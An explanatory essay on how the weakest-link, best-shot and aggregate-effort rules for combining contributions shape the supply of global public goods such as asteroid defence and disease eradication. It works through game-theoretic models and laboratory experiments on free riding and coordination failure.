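# Best-shot, weakest-link and aggregate-effort public goods in catastrophic risk reduction

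## Public goods and three ways contributions combine

A public good is a benefit that one person can enjoy without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be excluded from. Protection from a global catastrophe fits this description. A country that paid nothing towards deflecting an asteroid is as safe afterwards as the country that paid the whole bill. Economists expect people and states to supply too little of such goods, but the size of the shortfall depends on how contributions combine. They may add up (aggregate effort), only the largest may count (best shot), or the smallest may set the level for everyone (weakest link). Jack Hirshleifer, an economist at the University of California, Los Angeles, introduced this classification in 1983. Scott Barrett, an economist who works on international cooperation, later applied it to problems that states share, including asteroids, infectious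 disease and climate change. The classification is also relevant to advanced AI, where it is less obvious which rule applies.

### Free riding and underprovision

The lighthouse is the classic example of a public good, and Whiteside (2009) uses it to introduce the idea in a review of Barrett's *Why Cooperate?*. The light warns every ship (non-excludability), and one ship's use of it takes nothing from the next (non-rivalry). A high-seas fishery is non-excludable because international law lets nobody close it to others, but it is rival because a fish that one boat lands is gone for the rest.

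Barrett uses star-gazing as an everyday example of a public good in his chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006). He points out that one person's view of a meteor shower does not spoil another's, and that less light pollution improves the view for everyone nearby. Free riding means enjoying a public good while leaving others to provide it. A householder free rides by keeping a garden floodlight on while enjoying the dark sky made possible by the neighbours' shielded lamps.

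Suppose the street has ten houses, a lamp shield costs $50, and each shield darkens the sky enough to be worth $20 to every household. Each shield then brings $200 of benefit for $50, so the households would together gain the most by fitting all ten. But a household that buys a shield gets only $20 of that benefit, so if each household considers only its own gain, nobody buys one. Underprovision is the gap between what people supply and the amount that would maximize total benefits minus total costs, which here is the gap between zero shields and ten.

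The street with no shields is also a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. A Nash equilibrium can be good for everyone, as when a whole country drives on the right and no driver gains by moving to the left. It can also be a mediocre outcome that people are stuck in. Sweden drove on the opposite side from its neighbours until 1967, when it switched to reduce accidents, a change no driver could usefully have made alone.

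Within a country, the state deals with much of this by force. National defence protects taxpayers and tax evaders alike, so governments fund it through compulsory taxes, and some also conscript soldiers. Nobody can tax or conscript states, so they can only act voluntarily, either alone or together under a treaty that each may decline to join. In *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods*, a commentary for Resources, Barrett counted 192 states with no world government above them, which is why he thinks global public goods are harder to supply than national ones.

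Not everything desirable for the world is a global public good. EPAR (2016), a policy research group at the University of Washington, collected competing definitions of the term. The one it takes from Barrett requires that successful provision make "people everywhere better off". Anomaly (2009), in a review of *Why Cooperate?*, argues that Barrett stretches this condition when he counts the protection of human rights, or bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement, as global public goods. Some people oppose those outcomes and many have no opinion on them. Anomaly would reserve the concept for outcomes that everyone can recognise as beneficial, whatever their moral commitments. Preventing the destruction of civilisation clearly meets that standard, although particular ways of preventing it may not.

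### Anarchia and the three rules

Before Hirshleifer, economists mostly assumed that the amount of a public good was the sum of individual contributions. His counterexample was Anarchia, an imaginary low-lying island with no government, where each resident maintains the dike along one stretch of coast at a height of their choosing. Floodwater comes in over the lowest stretch and covers the whole island, so a resident with a five-metre dike is protected only to two metres if a neighbour's dike is two metres high. *The Attack and Defense of Weakest-Link Networks* credits this story as the origin of the term "weakest link".

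Hirshleifer put the best shot at the opposite end from the weakest link. He had in mind cases where one prize is overwhelmingly important to the community and any member's effort might win it. For example, if several missile-defence batteries surround a city and a single nuclear missile is on its way, one interception saves everyone and a second adds nothing. Aggregate effort, the ordinary case, lies between the two, and every unit counts the same whoever supplies it. Greenhouse gas emissions work this way because their effect on the atmosphere depends on the total, not on where they come from.

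Write x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for the contributions of n actors and X for the level of the public good that all of them enjoy. The aggregation rule, which Hirshleifer called the social composition function, is the formula that leads from the contributions to X:

- Weakest link: X = min(x₁, …, xₙ)
- Best shot: X = max(x₁, …, xₙ)
- Aggregate effort: X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

If three actors contribute 2, 3 and 5 units, X is 2 under the weakest-link rule, 5 under best shot and 10 under aggregate effort. One more unit raises X to 11 under aggregate effort, no matter who gives it. Under the weakest-link rule, it raises X only if it comes from the actor at 2 (or goes to that actor as aid), and under best shot only if it comes from the actor at 5. The rule therefore determines whose extra effort raises X, which matters at least as much for policy as the total effort.

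Real cases often don't fit the formulas exactly. Economists call a public good weaker-link when the smallest contribution counts most but larger ones still help somewhat, and better-shot when the largest counts most but smaller ones still help. Arce and Sandler (2001), in *Transnational public goods*, consider these intermediate rules common in cooperation between countries and give dike building as one example.

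### Barrett's categories

Barrett's *Why Cooperate?* (2007) has a chapter on each of Hirshleifer's three rules, under slightly different names, and adds two more categories. The examples below are Barrett's and date from that period.

| Barrett's category | What supply depends on | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort | One state, or a few acting together | max | Deflecting an asteroid |
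| Weakest link | The states that contribute least | min | Eradicating smallpox or polio |
| Aggregate effort | The combined efforts of all states | sum | Slowing climate change |
| Mutual restraint | States agreeing on what not to do | varies | Giving up ozone-destroying chemicals |
| Coordination | States agreeing on what to do | varies | Keeping international time |

Mutual restraint and coordination describe the kind of agreement states need, not additional ways contributions combine. In his chapter for the International Task Force on Global Public Goods, Barrett uses ozone protection as an example of mutual restraint and also calls it a summation good, because the ozone layer responds to total emissions. Each country might like the others to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals while it keeps using some, so an agreement needs enforcement.

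Coordination needs much less, because once a standard is in general use, a country that departs from it mainly hurts itself. Barrett's 2007 Carnegie Council talk, also titled *Why Cooperate?*, uses the example of international time. The task force chapter uses air traffic, where pilots and controllers must share a language. States may still settle on a poor standard, and then they need to talk to each other to leave it.

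### The rule belongs to the task

The rules in a table like this apply to tasks, not to whole hazards. Guarding against one hazard usually involves several tasks, so putting all asteroid defense under best shot or all disease control under weakest link would be too simple.

With a few added details, Anarchia can illustrate how all three rules can apply to the same flood. The dikes follow the weakest-link rule. Predicting the next storm surge is closer to best shot, since the islanders need one good forecast and gain nothing from worse ones. If the sea gets in anyway, pumping out the water is aggregate effort, because every pump adds to the total removed.

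Polio involves two kinds of public good, and both examples come from Barrett. Knowing how to make a vaccine is a best-shot good. Jonas Salk and Albert Sabin each developed one in the United States with money from the March of Dimes, a private American foundation, and the whole world then used their work. Eradicating polio with those vaccines is a weakest-link good, because a disease that still circulates in one country is not eradicated. The two rules have different implications for who should pay. Climate change divides in a similar way. Cutting emissions is an aggregate-effort good, while discovering a cheap substitute for fossil fuel would be a best-shot good, because one successful laboratory could supply the knowledge to everyone.

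The rule also depends on what else the actors can do. Brooks makes this point against the Anarchia story in *Weak Links in the Theory of Weakest-Link Public Goods*. He imagines a square island split into equal halves between two residents, so that each has a stretch of coast as long as two sides of the square. If one refuses to build a dike, the other can still enclose his own half by adding a dike across the middle of the island, which means building three sides' length of dike instead of two. He then stays dry whatever his neighbour does, so the two can have different levels of protection, which the formula X = min does not allow.

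Separate protection is wasteful but possible. If the first resident encloses his half and the second then dikes only her own coast, they build five sides in total, when four would have protected the whole island. Brooks finds the same option in other stock examples, such as the wartime convoy that economists like to say moves at the speed of its slowest ship. He notes that in the Second World War, Atlantic convoys left behind ships with engine trouble, and the *Queen Mary* made most of the crossing unescorted, relying on her speed.

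How far this damages the weakest-link idea depends on whether an actor can build the inner wall. Barrett quotes a World Health Organization warning that no nation can keep out drug-resistant infections through its own efforts alone, since they arrive with travel and trade, though he adds that good public health at home gives partial protection. That sounds more like a weaker link than a strict minimum. With eradication there is no inner wall, because the goal is for the disease to exist nowhere. Brooks's objection is therefore best used to check, in each proposed weakest-link case, whether a careful actor can buy safety separately and at what extra cost.

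### Hirshleifer's ranking

Hirshleifer predicted from his three rules that underprovision would be considerably milder for weakest-link goods than for aggregate-effort goods, and worst for best-shot goods. He expected free riding to follow the same order.

Under weakest link, a resident of Anarchia who skimps on her dike is not protected by her neighbours' dikes, and she floods along with them. Under aggregate effort, other people's contributions can partly replace one's own. Under best shot, they can replace it entirely, so each actor capable of the decisive effort has a reason to wait for somebody else to make it.

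Jack and David Hirshleifer later reduced the weakest-link case to a two-player game, which Brooks reproduces. Building costs each player 1, and each receives a benefit of 2 only if both build. If both build, each ends up with 1. A player who builds alone loses 1, and a player who does not build gets 0. Neither player gains by leaving the work to the other, because a player whose partner builds does better by building too. The game has three Nash equilibria: both build, neither builds, or each builds with probability one half. The Hirshleifers thought it "sensible" to expect both players to build, but that is a guess about how people behave and does not follow from the mathematics of the game.

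Protection can be too low even when no one free rides. Brooks works through the standard case in which two residents want dikes of different heights. The one who wants more stops at the other's height, because anything above it is wasted, so the island's dike is lower than it would be if they chose a height by counting their benefits together. They can be expected to reach the best height without help only if they both want the same height.

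Hirshleifer thought his ranking explained why, as historians had noticed, disasters bring out an extraordinary amount of unselfish behaviour. When a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty, the situation comes close to the weakest-link rule, and people no longer gain by shirking. But solidarity or fear of disgrace could also produce this behaviour, so it is weak evidence for the ranking.

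The best-shot end of the ranking looks harder to reconcile with Barrett's Resources commentary, in which he expects a single country to pay for deflecting a massive asteroid by itself, given how much it stands to lose. According to the Richmond Fed's *Asteroid Defense and Types of Public Goods* (2015), best-shot goods may be easier to supply, because one rich country suffices, or may suffer more from free riding, because everyone else can leave it to that country. If one country deflects the asteroid and the others pay nothing, there is a great deal of free riding but no underprovision. Underprovision arises when the effort is worth its cost to the world but not to any single country, or when several countries could afford it and each waits for another. A test of Hirshleifer's ranking therefore has to measure separately how many actors leave the cost to others and how far the supply falls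 short.

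## How far voluntary provision falls short under each rule

To check Hirshleifer's ranking, we need a model that quantifies effort, cost and protection. Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* builds a simple one for computer systems, whose reliability depends on how hard many programmers and administrators work. The model applies equally well to countries guarding against a catastrophe.

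Each actor i chooses an effort xᵢ, which costs cᵢ per unit, and gains vᵢ if the protection works. The efforts combine into X under one of the three rules, and the protection works with probability P(X). More effort always raises P, but each further unit raises it by less than the one before. Actor i's expected payoff is

vᵢP(X) − cᵢxᵢ

The joint optimum is the set of efforts that maximizes the sum of everyone's payoffs. Underprovision is the distance between that optimum and the Nash equilibrium.

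In a worked example with five countries, v = 10, c = 1 and P(X) = 1 − e^(−X), each unit of X removes about 63% of the remaining risk. The slope of P is e^(−X), which is the rate at which a little more effort raises the probability.

### Five identical countries

Under aggregate effort, a country that adds a little more effort gains 10e^(−X) per unit and pays 1. It stops when the two are equal, at X = ln 10 ≈ 2.3, where P = 0.90. The five countries together gain 50e^(−X) per unit, so their joint optimum is X = ln 50 ≈ 3.9, where P = 0.98. Acting separately, they accept a 10% chance of failure when 2% would be best for the group.

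With this form of P, the equilibrium risk is c/v and the optimal risk is c/(nv), where n is the number of countries. The equilibrium risk is therefore n times the optimal risk, however large the stake v is. Raising v to 1,000, for example, lowers the two risks to 0.1% and 0.02% but leaves their ratio unchanged. Varian also finds that adding identical countries doesn't change the equilibrium total but raises the optimal total, since more countries benefit from each unit. With a hundred countries and the original v, the equilibrium risk is still 10%, but the optimal risk is 0.1%.

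Under the weakest-link rule, each country matches the lowest effort among the others, up to the level it would choose for itself, which is again ln 10, or about 2.3. If all five countries match at that level, P = 0.90. This is also the joint optimum, because raising X by one unit now takes five units of effort, one from each country. Setting the five countries' combined marginal benefit, 50e^(−X), equal to 5 gives the same X as setting a single country's marginal benefit, 10e^(−X), equal to 1.

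Every lower matched level is an equilibrium too. If all five countries exert effort of 1, then P = 0.63, and no country gains by changing its effort alone. If all exert none, there is no protection, and one country's effort would change nothing. Each country's payoff is 6.7 at the top of the range, 5.3 when all exert effort of 1, and zero when all exert none. All five prefer the top, but the model doesn't guarantee that they reach it. Varian calls it "natural" to expect the best equilibrium, though laboratory groups often settle on a lower one.

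Under best shot, one country supplies ln 10 and the other four supply nothing. The supplier gets a payoff of 6.7 and the others get 9 each, so none of the others wants to take over. The optimum is for one country to supply ln 50. The probabilities of catastrophe under voluntary provision and at the optimum are the same as under aggregate effort.

| Rule | P in equilibrium | P at joint optimum | Total effort in equilibrium | Total effort at joint optimum |
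|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | 0.90 | 0.98 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| Weakest link | 0 to 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 to 11.5 | 11.5 |
| Best shot | 0.90 | 0.98 | 2.3 | 3.9 |

Weakest link is the only rule here under which voluntary effort can reach the optimum, as Hirshleifer predicted. But the countries are no safer than under the other rules. At best they reach 0.90, which the other rules deliver even with free riding, and they pay five times as much for it. The shortfall disappears only because protection costs more under this rule, which lowers the optimum.

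### When countries differ

Suppose one of the five countries values protection at only 2. Under aggregate effort, the other four supply the same total as before, so P stays at 0.90. P also stays at 0.90 under best shot, because one of those four supplies 0.90.

Under the weakest-link rule, the reluctant country will contribute at most ln 2 ≈ 0.7, so P can't exceed 0.50. The joint optimum is now where 42e^(−X) = 5, at X ≈ 2.1 and P ≈ 0.88. This gap of 38 percentage points is far larger than the 8-point gap under the other rules with identical countries, so one reluctant country is enough to reverse Hirshleifer's ranking.

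Hirshleifer (1985), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, drew the same situation for two actors, A and B, correcting a diagram from his 1983 paper whose curves were drawn as if the larger contribution still mattered a little. Each actor's best reply is to match the other's contribution up to its own preferred level and give no more than that. A, who wants less, stops matching at point F, and B stops at a higher point, G. Every matched level up to F is an equilibrium, and Hirshleifer expected the actors to end up at F. The efficient level lies between F and G. In the five-country example, F is at 0.7, G is at 2.3 and the efficient level is 2.1.

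Below F, everyone gains by moving up, so the actors only need to coordinate. Between F and G, one actor can gain only at the other's expense, and reassurance won't get A to move, though payment might. Going from 0.7 to 2.1 would lower the reluctant country's payoff by about 0.7 and raise the other four's combined payoff by about 9.5, so they could easily afford to compensate it.

Varian's results on group size also change when actors differ. If actors have the same values but their costs of effort vary at random, a larger group will tend to include both a member with lower costs and a member with higher costs than any in a small group. Larger groups are therefore safer under aggregate effort, where the member with the lowest costs determines the equilibrium, and less safe under weakest link, where the member with the highest costs does.

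Free riding is also extreme under aggregate effort. The actor with the highest ratio of v to c supplies everything and the rest supply nothing, even when another actor could do the work more cheaply. If one country has v = 10 and c = 1 and another has v = 4 and c = 0.5, the first has the higher ratio (10 versus 8), so it does all the work at twice what it would cost the second.

### Why best shot can be worse than aggregate effort

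Varian writes that best shot is "equivalent" to aggregate effort and that only the actor with the highest benefit-cost ratio will contribute. This holds for the five identical countries. There is always an equilibrium in which that actor supplies the good alone, but there can be other equilibria.

Suppose two countries value protection at 5 and 10, again with c = 1. If the first, with the lower valuation, supplies its preferred level, ln 5 ≈ 1.6, then P = 0.80. The second prefers P = 0.90, so under aggregate effort it would add the missing 0.7 units and raise its payoff from 8 to 8.3. The first would then cut back, and the second would replace what the first cut until it was supplying everything.

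Under best shot, only the larger effort counts, so the keener country can't add to the other's 1.6 units. To raise P from 0.80 to 0.90, it would have to provide all 2.3 units itself, leaving it a net benefit of 6.7. It gets 8 by contributing nothing. P = 0.80 is therefore an equilibrium, although the joint optimum for these two countries is 0.93.

A less eager country can end up as the sole supplier if it would supply enough protection that the keener one is willing to rely on it. Cornes and Hartley (2007), in *Weak links, good shots and other public good games*, work out the general condition. Each actor has a level of free protection at which it is indifferent between accepting that level and supplying its own preferred level. An actor can be the sole supplier if its preferred level is at least as high as every other actor's indifference level. In the two-country example, the keener country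 is indifferent at P = 0.67, so a partner that values protection at about 3 or more can be the sole supplier, but one that values it at 2 cannot.

Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, find a similar result in a different model, where a group of attackers under the best-shot rule faces a group of defenders under the weakest-link rule. In some equilibria, the attackers who value winning most leave all the effort to a member of their group who values it less.

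Cornes and Hartley also show that the would-be supplier may gain by paying someone else to take over. In their example, two players each have an income of 8, and each player's payoff is its remaining income multiplied by the level of the public good. If player 1 supplies alone, it contributes 4, and the payoffs are 16 for player 1 and 32 for player 2. If player 1 first gives 4 of its income to player 2, player 2 contributes 6 and the payoffs rise to 24 and 36. The transfer also settles who will act, since player 2 is now the only possible supplier.

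Acting in turn can produce the same bad result under aggregate effort. If the keener of the two countries moves first and commits to doing nothing, the other will supply its own 0.80, and the keener country is happy with that. Varian concludes that acting in turn never raises protection under aggregate effort and may lower it, and that the less eager actor should go first.

Under the weakest-link rule, it helps if actors move in sequence. The first mover knows that the second will match its contribution up to a point, so it has no reason to settle for less than the best equilibrium. Hirshleifer used this argument to defend his expectation that the actors would reach F. The argument holds only if later movers can see what earlier ones have done.

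### Varian's costs and Hirshleifer's

Varian and Hirshleifer disagree partly because of multiple equilibria and partly because they make different assumptions about cost. In Varian's model every unit costs an actor the same, so one country can supply the whole total at the same cost as five. Sharing the work, which is the main advantage of aggregate effort over best shot, then has no value. Hirshleifer's correction assumes rising marginal costs, meaning that each further unit costs more than the last.

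Suppose the same five countries, with v = 10, now face a cost of x²/2 for an effort of x. Under aggregate effort, all five now contribute 0.57 each, and P reaches 0.94 against an optimum of 0.98. Under best shot, a single country contributes 1.75, and P reaches only 0.83 against an optimum of 0.94. The countries' joint payoff falls short of the optimum by about 1.2 under aggregate effort and about 3.3 under best shot.

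This supports Hirshleifer's order for the two rules, although the result depends somewhat on the measure. The equilibrium risk is about 3.5 times the optimal risk under aggregate effort and 3 times under best shot.

Varian's model also leaves out how contributing reduces an actor's wealth. A country that has already spent heavily on protection may be less willing to spend more, which is another reason for several countries to share the work when the rule lets them. Varian notes that his extreme free-riding result, in which one actor pays for everything, comes from the form of the payoff. He considered changes in wealth a secondary concern for computer security, but they would matter more for a project that takes a noticeable share of national income.

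### The volunteer's dilemma

In the cases discussed so far, some country always supplies the best-shot good, and the only question is which one. But the countries may also all wait for each other, and then none of them supplies it.

Diekmann (1985) modeled this as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*. Each of n players either volunteers, at a cost c, or does nothing. If at least one volunteers, every player receives a benefit b, which is larger than c. Effort is all or nothing, so c is the cost of the whole job. Neither choice is always best, since a player does better by volunteering if nobody else will and by doing nothing otherwise.

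The game has n equilibria in which one particular player volunteers and the rest don't. As Diekmann (1993) points out, players usually can't reach any of these without coordination, because nothing marks out who should go. There is also an equilibrium in which all players behave alike, each doing nothing with some probability q. For a player to be willing to leave the choice to chance, both options must pay the same:

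- Volunteering gives b − c for certain.
- Doing nothing gives b unless all the other n − 1 players also do nothing, so it is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average.

Setting these equal gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)). The chance that all n players do nothing is qⁿ, or

(c/b)^(n/(n−1))

If volunteering costs a tenth of the benefit, the chance that nobody volunteers is 1% with two players and 7.7% with ten. Each player volunteers with probability 0.9 when there are two but only about 0.23 when there are ten, and the extra players don't make up for that drop.

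Even when the group succeeds, it may waste effort, because several players may volunteer when one is enough. Each player's expected payoff is b − c, the same as from volunteering with certainty, so the chance to free ride benefits no one on average. The group's total expected payoff is (n − 1)c lower than it would be with one designated volunteer.

In *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma*, Bergstrom (2012) removed the duplicated effort by letting the group choose one volunteer to act, but the chance that nobody acts still rises with group size. However, *Let George Do It*, which also analyses Diekmann's game, observes that it isn't hard to find large groups that have overcome their free-rider problems.

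For catastrophes, the ratio of cost to benefit, c/b, matters more than the number of players. As the group grows, the chance that nobody acts rises towards c/b but never exceeds it. If preventing a disaster costs a thousandth of what each capable country would lose, the chance that none of ten such countries acts is less than 0.05%. Diffusion of responsibility is a bigger danger when prevention is expensive for the country that undertakes it, or when countries doubt that the threat is real and so put a low value on the benefit.

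### Between the extremes

The model's three rules are special cases of a formula that covers weaker-link and better-shot goods as well. Cornes and Hartley, building on a 1993 paper by Cornes, analyse

X = (β₁x₁^ρ + β₂x₂^ρ + … + βₙxₙ^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The β's weight the actors' contributions, so some actors can count for more than others. When every β equals 1, ρ = 1 gives aggregate effort. Values of ρ below 1 give weaker-link goods, which approach weakest link as ρ falls towards minus infinity. Values above 1 give better-shot goods, which approach best shot as ρ rises towards infinity.

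The value of ρ affects how much a small increase in each country's effort raises X. Suppose one country contributes 2 and another 5, with equal weights. At ρ = −1, a small increase by the country contributing 2 raises X by 6.25 times as much as the same increase by the other country. At ρ = 2, the country contributing 5 has the larger effect, by a factor of 2.5.

Better-shot goods, like best-shot goods, typically have several equilibria. Cornes and Hartley show that, for one common type of preferences, the equilibria match those of pure best shot when ρ is high enough, apart from borderline ties. One actor supplies everything, even though smaller contributions would still have counted. At somewhat lower values of ρ, a group of actors may share the work in equilibrium, but any smaller subset of that group could also supply the good and would supply more of it, so having fewer contributors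 can be better.

Cornes and Hartley's results for weaker-link goods are less reassuring than Hirshleifer's. When ρ is below 1, they find only one equilibrium with a positive supply, so the problem of many matched levels disappears. But as the rule gets closer to weakest link, that equilibrium approaches a matched level below the best one, and this level falls as the number of players grows.

This happens because the formula is smooth. Near the weakest-link limit, X rises by about one unit if all five countries raise their effort by one unit, and when their efforts are equal, each country accounts for a fifth of that rise. A country in the running example therefore weighs a gain of 2e^(−X) against a cost of 1 and stops raising its effort at ln 2, where P = 0.50. Under the exact minimum, the same countries could have reached P = 0.90. With ten countries, effort under the smooth formula falls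 to zero.

The 0.50 forecast does not apply to every good that is nearly weakest-link, because another intermediate formula behaves differently. Hirshleifer's correction ranks contributions from smallest to largest and assigns a weight to each rank, with the heaviest weight on the smallest contribution. If the weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, contributions of 2, 3 and 5 give X = 2 + 1.5 + 1.25 = 4.75.

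With weights of this kind, if all countries start at the same level, a cut by one counts in full because that country becomes the smallest contributor, while an increase counts for little because it becomes the largest. Countries therefore still have a reason to match each other, and many matched levels are still equilibria. If the largest of the five contributions carries a quarter of the weight of the smallest and the other weights fall in between, the equilibria run from P = 0.60 to P = 0.90, so allowing some substitution has removed the worst outcomes and kept the best one.

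The two formulas give different losses of protection when one of several countries making equal effort cuts back slightly. If protection falls by nearly as much as that country's effort, the countries have a good chance of keeping each other's effort high. If the others' existing effort makes up for most of the cut, each country has a reason to do a little less.

### Private information about costs

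All these calculations assume that the actors know each other's costs and values, but governments often don't. *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information and the "Weakest Link"* (Barbieri and Malueg, 2011) considers countries trying to keep advanced weapons from a common enemy, who will look for them wherever the guard is weakest. Each country knows its own cost of guarding but not the others'.

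Under the weakest-link rule, a country's extra effort helps only if all the others are contributing more than it is. A country can check this when costs are known, but when costs are private it has to discount the benefit by the probability that the others will contribute enough. Any country whose cost is below the highest possible level therefore contributes less than it would like to see supplied, and each country's caution gives the others reason to contribute less.

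In Barbieri and Malueg's main example, the public good is worth X − X²/2 to each country, so an extra unit is worth 1 − X. Costs per unit vary between 0 and 1. If everyone knew the costs, the best equilibrium would be 1 minus the highest of them. With private costs, a country whose cost is c chooses

x = 1 − c/H(c)

where H(c) is the probability that all the others have costs below c. The formula applies when c/H(c) rises with c, which requires low costs to be common. The expected level of the public good is then 1 − nE[c], where E[c] is the average cost.

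Suppose the probability that a country's cost is below c is √c, which makes the average cost one third. In the best equilibrium, two countries supply 0.50 on average if they know each other's costs and 0.33 if each knows only its own. If a third country of the same kind joins, expected supply falls to 0.40 with known costs and to zero with private costs, even in the best equilibrium. This stylized example shows how uncertainty can stop countries from cooperating even when all of them would be willing to contribute if they knew each other's costs.

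If the countries can announce their exact costs before choosing their efforts, they can all do as well as in the best equilibrium with known costs. The highest announced cost sets the common level of effort. It is an equilibrium for every country to tell the truth, even though nobody can verify the announcements. A country that exaggerates its cost risks getting less protection than it wants, and one that understates its cost gains nothing and may end up with a higher level than it prefers.

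This result holds only if countries can communicate fairly openly. Barbieri and Malueg also consider countries that can reveal only whether their situation is favourable, perhaps because intelligence agencies won't share the details. Honest reporting is then no longer an equilibrium.

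## What laboratory experiments show

Game theory doesn't predict which common level of effort a weakest-link group will reach. Under best shot, it predicts that one actor will make the whole contribution, but people may refuse to accept such an unequal result. Economists have studied both questions by having volunteers, mostly students, play the games for money.

*An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) compared all three rules using pairs of players. When one player chose after seeing the other's contribution, the results strongly confirmed the theory for every rule. When both players chose at the same time, they made only "partial progress" towards the theoretical ideal.

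A weakest-link good is easiest to supply efficiently when two players choose in turn. Cartwright, Gillet and Van Vugt (2013) report in *Leadership by Example in the Weak-Link Game* that Hirshleifer's prediction of efficient supply also works well in groups of three, but less well in larger groups.

### First movers learn to give nothing

In *Considerations of Fairness and Strategy*, Prasnikar and Roth (1992) studied a two-player best-shot game. The first player chose how many units of the good to provide, and the second saw that number before choosing. Both benefited from the larger of the two amounts. The first unit was worth $1.00 to each player, and each further unit was worth 5 cents less than the one before. Each unit cost its provider 82 cents.

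A player acting alone would provide four units at 82 cents each, since the fourth is worth 85 cents and the fifth only 80. If the first player provides nothing, the second does best to provide four, which leaves the first with $3.70 and the second with 42 cents. If the first player provides four, the payoffs are reversed, because the second has no reason to add more.

Players kept the same role for ten rounds and met a new partner each time. Roth and Erev (1995) report in *Learning in Extensive-Form Games* that some players knew both players had the same payoffs, and that every first mover in this condition had learned before the tenth round to give nothing. In the other condition, players knew only their own payoffs, and not all first movers learned to give nothing. In both conditions, though, the most common outcome by the tenth round was that the first player gave zero and the second gave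 four. Harrison and Hirshleifer's best-shot players, who also knew only their own payoffs, behaved similarly.

The difference makes sense because a first mover who knows the partner's payoffs can work out that the partner will provide the good, while one who doesn't has to find out by trying. Free riding on a best-shot good should therefore be easier when everyone can see how much the likely supplier stands to lose.

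The good was also badly undersupplied. The two players together would gain most from 12 units, because the twelfth is worth 45 cents to each, or 90 cents in total. They would then have $7.56 between them, compared with $4.12 from four units.

It is a little surprising that second movers accept this, since people often reject unequal outcomes in other experiments. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The most common proposal is an even split, and responders usually reject offers below 30%, although in theory the proposer should take almost everything.

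Prasnikar and Roth attribute the contrast to how generosity affects a player's earnings in each game. In the ultimatum game, a proposer who offers more is less likely to be rejected, so generosity can raise earnings. In the best-shot game, a first mover who provides one unit gives the second mover a reason to provide none, and earns 18 cents.

### The same payoffs under aggregate effort and best shot

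In *What Makes an Allocation Fair?*, Andreoni, Brown and Vesterlund (2002) used the same payoff table for best shot and aggregate effort to find out how much of this behaviour comes from the best-shot rule itself. They recruited 126 students at the University of Wisconsin, 42 for each of three games. The students played 14 rounds with changing partners. Each unit cost 10 cents. A Red player acting alone would provide nine units and a Blue player eight, while the joint optimum was 17. When the players moved in sequence, Red went first.

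| Game | Predicted units from Red and Blue | Games matching the prediction, last five rounds | Average supply, last five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort, choosing at once | 9 and 0 | 1% | 7.16 |
| Aggregate effort, in sequence | 0 and 8 | 17% | 6.55 |
| Best shot, in sequence | 0 and 8 | 61% | 7.33 |

Free riding was much more common under best shot, as Hirshleifer expected. In most of the later best-shot games, Red contributed nothing and left Blue to provide the good, although Red valued it slightly more than Blue did. Cornes and Hartley's theory allows this outcome.

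Andreoni and colleagues attribute the difference between the rules to the alternatives players had. Under aggregate effort, a few units from Red would make the outcome more equal and leave Blue better off, so Blue can reasonably resent getting none. Under best shot, those units are wasted if Blue provides eight, so Blue may find it easier to accept being the only provider.

The evidence on underprovision is weaker. Under aggregate effort, average supply over all 14 rounds was 8.55 units when players chose simultaneously and 7.15 when they chose in sequence, compared with 6.86 under best shot. That fits Hirshleifer's ranking, but in the last five rounds best shot had the highest average of the three, and all three were less than half the joint optimum.

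Two features of these experiments may have made best shot perform better than it would elsewhere. Every unit cost the same, so splitting contributions among the players would not have lowered the total cost. The players also moved in a fixed order, which determined who would be left to contribute and ruled out a volunteer's dilemma.

### Weakest link in large groups

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*, ran the best-known test of the weakest-link rule, with groups of 14 to 16 undergraduates at Texas A&M University. Crawford (1991), in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, describes the design. Each student chose an effort from 1 to 7 without talking to the others, and the experimenters then announced the lowest choice. A student's payoff in cents was

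60 + 20 × (lowest effort in the group) − 10 × (own effort)

If everyone chooses 7, each student gets $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each gets 70 cents. A student who chooses 7 when somebody else chooses 1 gets only 10 cents. It is a Nash equilibrium for everyone to choose the same number, whichever of the seven it is, and every student prefers the one where they all choose 7.

Some students went on to play further versions of the game, in the order shown here.

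| Group | Cost of a unit of effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 14–16 students | 10 cents | 72% at effort 1 within ten rounds |
| The same 14–16 students | Nothing | 96% at effort 7 by the fifth round |
| The same 14–16 students | 10 cents | 84% at effort 1 within five rounds |
| Pairs, new partner each round | 10 cents | No clear trend |
| Pairs, same partner throughout | 10 cents | 90% at effort 7 within seven rounds |

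When effort was free, 84% of the students chose 7 in the first round, so confusion about the game doesn't explain the collapse. Unusual timidity doesn't explain it either, because most of those who later played with a fixed partner reached the highest effort level, even though they had already seen effort collapse twice in their large group.

A simplified choice between efforts of 7 and 1 shows why group size matters so much. Effort 1 pays 70 cents for certain. Effort 7 pays 60 cents more if all the others choose 7 and 60 cents less if any of them chooses 1, so it is the better bet only if the chance that all the others choose 7 is above one half. With one partner, a student needs to be more than 50% confident that the partner will choose 7. With 14 others who choose independently, the student needs to be about 95% confident in each one.

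Crawford makes a similar point about stability. In a large weakest-link group, the best equilibrium is unstable because if even one member switches to low effort, everyone else does better by switching too. When people from a large population meet in pairs, a member who switches affects only one partner at a time, so high effort can remain the better choice for the rest.

Small group size was not enough by itself, though, as the results for pairs with changing partners show. In a fixed pair, a player can choose a high effort at a loss for a round or two to show the partner that it is safe to do the same. That signal is much less useful when the player will have a different partner in the next round.

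These results are a problem for Hirshleifer's optimism about weakest links. He was right that nobody gains by leaving the work to others, but the large groups still moved toward the worst equilibrium, where each student earned little more than half of what was available. Removing the temptation to free ride does not help much if people doubt that others will contribute enough. Hirshleifer's argument for the best equilibrium also requires people to see each other's contributions, which the students couldn't do within a round.

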